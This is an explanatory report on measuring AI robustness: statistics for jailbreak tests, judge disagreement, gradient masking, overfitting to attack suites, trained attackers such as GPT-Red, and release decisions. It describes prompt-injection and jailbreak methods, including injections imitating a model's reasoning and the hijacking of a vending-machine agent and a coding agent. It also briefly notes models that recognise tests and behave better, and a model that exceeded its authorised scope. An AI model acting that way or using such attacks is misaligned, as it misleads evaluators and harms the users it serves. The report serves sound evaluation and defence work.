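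Wan and colleagues then tested how much this matters by scoring the same answers with different judges. They attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with GCG, using 520 requests per model, and scored the answers with eight automated judges from the reviewed papers. The first author also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. The judges all agreed on 928 answers, but successes were so rare that the remaining 112 could determine the ranking.

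| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The models are about equally robust according to the human labels. A researcher using the HarmBench classifier could report that Llama 3 is more robust, and one using OpenAI Moderation could report the opposite. The difference under the HarmBench classifier is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The models' scores are within a point of each other under the other six judges.

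The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and it scores the answer without the request. It flagged 34 answers from Llama 3 that the human had not counted as successes, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The published counts imply that it wrongly flagged 6.9% of Llama 3's harmless answers and 2.2% of Llama 2's, much like the judge in the example above.

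Some of the disagreement between judges comes from different values rather than mistakes. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it as violent and two others treated it as parody. The person labelling the answers also had to choose a rule, and counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, but counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if they would not work.

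The cutoff for counting an answer as a success can matter as much as the definition of success. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting every answer rated 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only those rated 5 gave 1.3%.

Large differences remained under every judge. A second attack, which disables refusal inside the model, always beat GCG by at least 58 points. Wan and colleagues tested only English requests from one dataset, on two models that are now old, and relied on one person's labels. Their percentages may not carry over to current models, but the choice of judge can still affect a comparison between two models that both fail on a few percent of requests.

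### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, a test's score has some error because the test covers only some of the possible requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out what a test of a given size can establish.

A test with no failures sets an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with *n* = 520 gives

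> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%

A model with a failure rate above 0.57%, or about one in 174, would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 520 prompts. A quick approximation of this bound is 3 divided by the number of prompts. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and attacks missing from the suite may succeed far more often.

Telling two models apart takes many more prompts. Suppose one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts needed for each model is

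> n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, the formula gives about 3,679, as Kaur reports. At that sample size, the tester would expect about 37 failures from one model and 18 from the other. If the tester does not know in advance which model should be better, the required number rises to 4,670. With the 400 text prompts in HarmBench, the tester would expect four failures from one model and two from the other, and would detect the difference only 18.7% of the time.

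Kaur's calculation treats the two sets of results as independent samples. A tester who sends the same prompts to both models can often use fewer prompts, because only those on which the models' results differ help show which model is better. In the best case, where every prompt that breaks the better model also breaks the worse one, about 1,200 prompts would be enough.

A published difference between two models can be due to chance. Anthropic's newer injection benchmark has 1,130 attacks, and the single-attempt success rates were 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attack ran once, those rates would correspond to about two, six and 35 successes. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two Opus models, but not the difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

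### Related prompts

Prompts from one template or seed, like those in IBM's test, count for less because they tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by

> 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per group and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is an approximation. A tester who needs an exact bound should use a statistical model of the groups instead of putting 153 into the earlier formula.

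Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that, with five answers sampled per prompt (1,640 in total), 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. From these prompt counts, a reader can estimate the share of prompts that can draw a harmful answer, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of answers that are harmful is closer to what users experience, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

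### How much a passed test proves

A pass is strong evidence only if a weak model would probably have failed. Let q₁ be the chance that one run of a test breaks an unacceptably weak model, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If *n* independent runs all fail to break the model, the likelihood ratio is

> [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The numerator is the chance of this result for a weak model, and the denominator is the chance for an acceptable one. The new odds that the model is weak are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The final column below assumes a 50% chance, before the test, that the model is weak. The rates are hypothetical and do not describe real attacks.

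| Test, with no successful attack | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, rare failures | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 520 prompts, commoner failures | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 campaign that mostly breaks weak models | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 5 campaigns that break nearly all models | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 12% |
| 5 campaigns that break weak and good models equally | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 50% |

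A campaign here means a full attempt by an expert or an automated attacker, who adjusts each prompt after seeing the last answer. It counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. One campaign that separates weak models from good ones is slightly more useful for comparing models than five that barely separate them. Matching that one campaign would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at the rates in the first row.

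An attack that breaks weak and robust models alike is uninformative whether it succeeds or fails. A success multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀, which is 9 for the campaign in the third row but only 1.06 for one of the campaigns in the fourth. Both have a 90% success rate against weak models, so a high ASR alone does not show that an attack is a useful test. The tester also has to run it on models believed to be robust.

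At low failure rates, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 prompts and the rates in the first row, one failure gives a ratio of 1.54, while none gives 0.77. Kaur also argues that the order reverses at higher rates, and that at 1% a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. At that rate both results favour the model, because we would expect a weak model to fail about five times in 520 prompts.

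The formula gives exact answers only if q₁ and q₀ are known. Estimating q₁ requires a reference model known to be weak, and estimating q₀ requires one known to be acceptable, though it is harder to establish that a model is acceptable than that it is weak. If the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the q₁ measured on the reference model will be too high, and a pass will look like stronger evidence than it is.

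Kaur's paper, a preprint, has other limits. Its power figures assume failure rates because developers publish few real ones. It puts eight test suites on one scale, although one measures over-refusal and another is multiple-choice. An adaptive search might also find rare failures more efficiently than the paper's bounds for fixed prompts allow. Kaur considers this the most important open question.

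### Conditions for a fair comparison

A tester who wants to claim that one model is more robust than another should meet these conditions:

- Both models face an attacker with the same goal, access and resources. The tester can run one list of attacks on both or repeat the same search on each, but should not tune the attacks on one model and replay them on the other.
- The requests come from the same population, and complying with them would really be a failure. Identical wording is neither necessary nor enough. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, and that reusing one list is unfair if a developer has trained on it.
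- The attempt budget and the denominator match, and the tester reports more than one budget.
- The tester records each model's version and settings, and safeguards are on for both models or for neither.
- The judge applies a written criterion, and people check its verdicts on a sample of answers from each model. Wan and colleagues also suggest scoring the answers with a second judge to see whether the ranking holds.
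- The tester decides beforehand what difference would matter and runs enough prompts to detect it. The report then gives the number of failures, the number of independent trials and an interval for the difference.

Readers can seldom check the last condition from published results. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. Testers should also keep every prompt, answer and verdict, because a summary percentage is rarely enough to correct a mismatch later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because earlier researchers had not logged enough detail for their data to be reanalysed.

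## When a model passes the suite and is still weak

A weak model can pass an attack suite because the attacks malfunction on it, because its developer trained it on similar attacks, or because the suite stops where a real attacker would revise the attack and try again. Its score looks the same as a robust model's in all of these cases, but a tester can run some checks to tell these cases apart.

### Gradient masking

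Gradient masking means that damaging changes to an input exist, but the classifier's gradients don't lead an attack to them. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the network. The values 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so the gradient at 100 is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But raising the value from 100 to 105 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112. An attacker who may move each value by 8 can therefore change what the network receives by 16, so the rounding helps the attacker here even though it makes the gradient attack fail. Someone who knows about the rounding can get around it by computing the gradient as if the step were absent.

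The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three causes of gradient masking. RobustBench's entry rules exclude two of them, steps such as rounding and random choices. The third is running a network repeatedly and feeding each output back in, which can make the gradient vanish or grow too large to use.

The problem was common in published research. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on this effect, and the paper presented attacks that overcome each of its three types.

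Researchers who proposed defences then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke 13 defences whose developers had all tried to test them adaptively, as they report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single strategy would have worked against all 13. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone always has to fit the attack to the defence.

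### A defence that defeats AutoAttack

AutoAttack, released the same year, automates as much of this work as it can. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) shows how badly it can fail. The researchers put a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only this network on adversarial images, with a very small learning rate and for at most one pass through the training data. The combined model kept the classifier's clean accuracy. Projected gradient descent with 50 steps and five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few points, but an attack that worked around the gradient masking succeeded nearly every time.

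A reviewer who read the architecture would have had little reason to suspect gradient masking, because the front end doesn't round anything and it contains a shortcut connection, which usually helps gradients pass through a network.

Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, still worked to some extent on a single model of this kind. Boytsov and colleagues stopped it by combining three such models and picking one at random for each prediction. The random choice changes the scores, which makes it hard to use small score changes to judge whether the attack's last step helped. One of these ensembles, made of adversarially trained classifiers, had a robust accuracy of 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about 17 points above the leading model on RobustBench. Its accuracy fell to 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers also did well under AutoAttack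 but had virtually no accuracy left under the adaptive attack.

RobustBench would have rejected the ensemble because it makes random choices, but anyone can run AutoAttack on such a model privately. The program prints a warning when it detects randomness and recommends a version for randomised models, but Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss. The recommended version contains only gradient attacks, so gradient masking defeats it. A tester can also randomise a model by accident. Some networks switch off random units during training, and if the tester forgets to take the model out of training mode, it will behave much like a randomised ensemble during the attack.

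### Warning signs

It is a strong sign of masking when a black-box attack does better than the white-box ones, and AutoAttack flags this case. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) says that if the white-box attacks fail and the black-box attacks succeed only moderately, the defence probably combines masking with some real robustness. Another sign of masking is an attack that still fails after the tester removes the limit on how far the picture may change, because an attacker who may replace the whole picture should always be able to change the label.

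These signs can reveal masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat a list of five signs as a sufficient test. The list doesn't cover every case, and Popovic and colleagues are particularly concerned about defences that add random noise inside the network. Black-box and white-box attacks both do badly against Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble, for example, so comparing them gives no sign of masking.

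### The planted-weakness test

A tester can also check the attack directly, by giving it a model that certainly has a weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed such a test in 2022. It works as follows:

1. The tester takes a picture x and keeps the whole network except its last layer.
2. The tester creates two sets of random variants of x. The inner variants lie well within the permitted distance ε, and the boundary variants lie exactly at ε.
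3. The tester trains a new last layer to answer 0 for x and the inner variants, and 1 for the boundary variants. If the layer can't get all of them right, the tester skips the picture.
4. The tester runs the original attack on the modified network, starting from x. Every boundary variant is a permitted change that flips the answer, so an attack that finds nothing has missed a weakness that exists.
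5. The tester tries about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If random changes succeed just as often, the weakness was too easy to find and the test says little about the attack.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. The rest of the network stays the same, so any masking there hinders the attack as it did before. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old ones, because some attacks fail when scores are very large or very small.

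Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious faults in the original evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks that break these defences pass the test, which is good evidence that it separates adequate attacks from weak ones.

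Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. If the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified task, an attack could pass the test while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find a picture that the detector rejects. An adequate attack has to pass both tests.

A failed test shows that the evaluation can't be trusted, but doesn't prove that the defence is weak. A pass is a minimum requirement, because natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. The planted weakness has to be one that a competent attack could find, which rules out a cryptographic backdoor. Testers of language models would need a different construction, because jailbreaks have no distance limit at which to place the boundary variants.

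### Training on the suite

A working attack can give a misleading score if the developer has trained the model on it. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues' retrained models resisted every new string of a familiar kind but failed against a fresh search. Holding back some prompts does not prevent a misleading score if the developer trains on others from the same family. To find out whether the robustness is general, a tester has to hold back a whole family of attacks.

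OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) reports that training an image classifier against one kind of change often gave little protection against others, and sometimes made the classifier less resistant to them. In one example, OpenAI trained classifiers against increasingly large changes to every colour value. At first this also helped against attacks that limit the sum of all changes. With further training, resistance to those attacks fell, while resistance to the original kind stayed about the same.

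OpenAI's score for held-out attacks, called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), compares a model with one whose developer knew what was coming:

> UAR = 100 × (model's average accuracy under the new attack) / (average accuracy of models trained against that attack)

Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the accuracy of models trained against that attack. If the model averages 30% accuracy over a range of attack strengths and the models trained against the attack average 60%, the UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as if its developer had known the attack in advance. The range of strengths has to be wide, because OpenAI found that a narrow one can reverse the conclusion.

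Developers of agents have started to use held-out tests too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the classifier that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is better evidence than the improvement on shared ones, because any developer can fix the examples it has been given.

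OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests by July 2026. On several of OpenAI's own indirect prompt injection benchmarks, its newest model resisted more than 97% of the attacks. Like ART before them, such tests can no longer rank good models, and they don't show how a model would do against new attacks.

The same report gives an example of how much a set of known attacks can miss. An early version of GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, discovered a new family of attacks in which the injected text imitates the target's reasoning. The success rate of these attacks reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. After OpenAI trained later models on attacks from GPT-Red and its precursors, the rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

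### Many attacks, few techniques

A developer might try to avoid overfitting by training on more attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks gives a better defence. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small language models acting as agents, on 560 training tasks. Both tools learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each successful injection. The researchers collected all the injections that worked and trained the agents to resist them.

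On the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. He and colleagues then tested the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks absent from both training sets. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever attack worked best. "Rewards" means the agent practised and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without following the injection. "Imitation" means it learned to copy recorded correct actions.

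| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, and with 40 tasks even that could be partly chance. The others are one or two tasks. Still, the results show that a larger number of successful attacks does not guarantee a more robust agent. Imitation gave the lowest hijacking rates, but on Llama it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 40.21% to about 16%.

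He and his colleagues think the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning rewards by rewording it. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these measure variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool satisfied them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also says that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce many new ones that don't work.

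To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent. They then reduced these descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques, and a second model graded how well the list explained attacks the tools had never produced. A tool that kept discovering useful techniques should score higher as its list grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

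This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. PISmith produced about 19 attacks for each task it broke and RL-Hammer about 23, so the raw counts don't show that PISmith repeated itself more. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

He and colleagues' own attack tool receives an extra reward for new techniques:

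> extra reward = success × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

The reward for an attack is its success, which is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, multiplied by 1 minus a score for how well known techniques explain it. A working attack with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.8. An attack that fails gets no reward, even if it is new. The tool adds techniques to its list of known ones as it runs and keeps the old ones, so it can't get the same reward again by returning to an earlier technique.

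Agents trained on the resulting attacks did much better. Adaptive attackers hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks, and the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%. Some of the gain may come from a new training method that He and colleagues introduced at the same time. Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered, since a count of successful attacks mainly measures how active the attackers were.

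### Attackers who adapt

"Adaptive" has two meanings in this field, which He et al. name separately. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, as Tramèr et al. did. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the target and revises the attack based on the result, possibly hundreds of times. A static attack is text written in advance and used once.

In *PIPETTE*, static attacks against the two small hardened models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while adaptive attacks, which allowed about 250 revisions of each injection, hijacked up to 10% of the tasks. The two rates come from different sets of tasks, and the 40 used for the adaptive attacks were harder to defend, because simple attacks had already broken an unprotected model on all of them. But the attacker model had only about 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have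 done better.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same weakness in other defences, where stronger adaptive attacks bypassed protections against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The title means that a developer has to commit to a defence, and the attacker can study it before choosing an attack. A fixed suite reverses this order because its attacks existed before the defence.

In August 2026, an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found a 0.00% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 across 72 scenarios in the coding agent's auto mode. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then hijacked the same agent in roughly 60–80% of a small sample of attempts, described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which Rehberger published as wunderwuzzi.

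Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs, which ran the evaluation, tried each scenario ten times. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, which protected the test against overfitting. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacker never adapted to Opus 5 or to auto mode. Rehberger aimed one chain of attacks at the finished product. His rate measures how reliably that chain worked, not how often attacks succeed in general.

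A perfect score may also not carry over to another setting. The 0% in VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 came from one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Even with safeguards, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time.

### Two-faced test inputs

Someone who controls the test inputs can also make a weak classifier look robust by slightly altering those inputs. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) study this threat, called a two-faced attack, in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-faced Attacks*. For instance, a supplier could deliver a substandard model with altered test pictures. The auditor would measure a high robust accuracy, but the model would do worse on the customer's own pictures.

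Zhou and colleagues found that many types of model are vulnerable, and that more robust models tend to be more vulnerable. Adversarial training therefore doesn't protect against this kind of manipulation. An auditor can make the manipulation much harder by collecting the test pictures independently, or by downloading a public test set from its original source and checking the file hashes.

### The case for fixed suites

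One advantage of fixed suites, despite these failures, is that they need fewer runs of the agent. A static attack on He and colleagues' 40 tasks takes 40 runs. Their tree search allows 250 attempts per task, or up to 10,000 runs, and each attempt also needs an attacker model and a judge. A developer can run the static attack after every change to a model, but the tree search only occasionally.

Fixed suites are also good at catching regressions (failures that a new version introduces) because they are repeatable. Suppose a model resists 990 of 1,000 attacks, but only 940 after the developer compresses it to save memory. If both runs use the same attacks, settings and judge, the developer can see which attacks now succeed and look for the cause.

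Failing a suite is also much stronger evidence that a model is weak than passing is evidence that it is robust. An adaptive attacker can start with the suite's attacks, so a model that fails them would also fail against that attacker. A cheap suite can therefore reject a weak model before anyone pays for expert testing. Boytsov and colleagues, who showed how to defeat AutoAttack, still consider automatic evaluation a useful baseline.

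Shared suites also help researchers develop defences. *A Standardized Evaluation Framework for Automated Red Teaming and Robust Refusal*, which introduced HarmBench, presents a training method that makes models more robust to a wide range of attacks.

### Trained attackers

A trained attacker model can combine some of the repeatability of a suite with some of the adaptability of a human expert. The tester keeps the attacker's weights, the scenarios and the number of attempts allowed the same for every model. The attacker uses each response to write its next prompt, so the attacks are adapted to the model being tested.

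OpenAI built GPT-Red in this way, using as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. It trained GPT-Red together with a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing valid failures, and the defenders for resisting the attacks and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each training scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as success.

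OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios outside its training, taken from OpenAI's own copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

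OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of what it calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI also tested ordinary capabilities and over-refusal, and found that the model had not become more robust by refusing more. However, the model had already trained against GPT-Red, even though the test scenarios were new. GPT-5.6 may have learned the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, much as another model might learn the patterns in a published suite.

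In an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding agent with full access, and 5.83% with automatic review switched on. Anthropic paid for the evaluation. Because it used indirect injections, its results don't contradict OpenAI's 0.05%, but they show that figure doesn't measure the model's general resistance to prompt injection.

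Scores from trained attackers are also harder to compare than scores from a fixed list, partly because they depend heavily on the attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) cites tests of attackers trained with three different methods, all on the same benchmark and against the same target, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. With one attempt per case, the attackers succeeded 11%, 86% and 95% of the time, and a developer could report any of these as the model's attack success rate.

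Attackers also change over time. OpenAI trained progressively stronger ones over six months and used them in each new model since GPT-5.3. As with a new edition of a fixed suite, a tester who wants to compare releases has to run the new attacker on the old models too, or keep one attacker frozen and never train on its output. OpenAI can do this for its own models, but it keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it, so other developers and auditors can't repeat its tests or run them on a competitor's model.

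A trained attacker can also fail for a technical reason that resembles gradient masking. RL-Hammer and PISmith learn by generating a group of attacks and comparing each one's reward with the group's average:

> advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The training then makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely. If every attack in the group fails, all the rewards equal the average, so no attack has a positive advantage and the attacker learns nothing. *Climbing the Hill* describes such failures when training starts directly against a frontier model, and instead trains the attacker against a series of different targets. A low success rate may therefore mean that the attacker never learned to attack the model being tested. Running the same attacker on a model with a known weakness helps rule this out. Zimmermann and colleagues plant weaknesses in image classifiers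 for the same reason.

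## How test results enter the decision to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described much of its testing in a system card, the report that many developers publish with a new model. This case shows how a developer uses attack results to decide whether to release a model.

### From checkpoint to release

Testing starts before the model leaves the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass "blocking" alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use them widely as coding agents. The alignment tests check whether the model respects limits on its own initiative, so they complement attack tests but can't replace them.

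Next, OpenAI runs regression tests with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and the new model should refuse them. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, which gives some protection against overfitting.

A test set made up only of prompts that broke an older model can show that an old weakness has returned, but it exaggerates progress. Suppose the old and new models each fail on 10% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On the prompts that broke the old model, the old model fails 100% of the time and the new one 10%, even though they are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models score lower partly because the prompts were designed to break them.

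The multi-turn jailbreak test is better evidence of progress because its attackers read each answer and adjust, and they differ from the ones used in training. Astra passes a case only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. It did better than earlier models on this test too.

OpenAI scores indirect prompt injection by the average share of attacks resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. Because this average is per query, it doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, so readers can't compare those scores across system cards.

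OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, so the results show whether safety training worked, but not how often an attacker would succeed against ChatGPT. Outside testers then added results on prompt injection (Gray Swan) and alignment (UK AISI and Apollo Research).

OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release and has revised it several times since. In September it corrected a set of health scores after finding a misconfigured test, clarified how some alignment tests related to training, and added results for two more models. Anyone who relies on a system card should note which version they read.

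### Can a score stop a release?

OpenAI says it tests models without safeguards to ensure that their behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it gives no number for that bar. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review at each stage from training to deployment, involving an advisory group and a board committee. Developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

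Test results can lead a developer to withhold a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a failure of alignment, however, rather than a poor score on an attack suite.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant even though it did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on an adapted version of StrongREJECT. It still did better than an earlier GPT-5 model, and OpenAI traced some of the errors to the automated grader. A strict rule against releasing a model after any decline in robustness scores would be hard to apply, because a developer could block a model over a grader's mistakes.

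OpenAI changed its GPT-6.2 models before release because of a decline in jailbreak resistance. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing the decline. Thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. Moving a refusal boundary can make a model refuse more harmless requests, so the developer has to repeat the over-refusal tests too.

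Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, reports similarly mixed results. When Anthropic tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. In longer conversations, it handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but tracking and surveillance worse. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic released the model with a temporarily wider safety margin on its cyber safeguards, accepting more false alarms, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

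Anthropic's formal thresholds concern what a model can do. A model crosses one of them, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed it and applies the matching protections, including real-time classifiers, a bug bounty and ways to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. It then judges the remaining risk low but not negligible.

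The robustness of the safeguards matters most when a model could give dangerous help, because safety then depends on how hard that help is to extract. Developers have defined in some detail which capabilities trigger extra protection, but they rely on judgement to decide when the protection is strong enough.

Developers also describe their tests in ways that make the cards hard to compare. Anthropic states that its Opus 5 results include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, but this only distinguishes the released model from a "helpful-only" version that lacks them. A test could still run without the product's filters, as the fixed injection benchmark did. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from another developer, covers attacks in a single turn of recorded sessions, so its score does not account for an attacker who continues over several turns.

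Outside tests do not always settle whether a model is ready for release. For example, thezvi notes that UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cyber capability, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it behaves more carefully in tests than in use, its robustness scores will be too favourable.

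### Government testers

Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, test leading models before release. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers supply versions of their models with weaker guardrails.

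Testers want versions of the model with weakened guardrails because refusals get in the way of measuring capability. If a model refuses to attack a simulated network, the tester can't tell whether the attack would have succeeded. Testing these versions shows what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak, but not how hard the jailbreak would be.

The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August 2026 also concerns capability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments of how well advanced models can carry out attacks. The results don't measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injections. An executive order of 2 June had called for the framework, and the government invites developers to take part but can't compel them.

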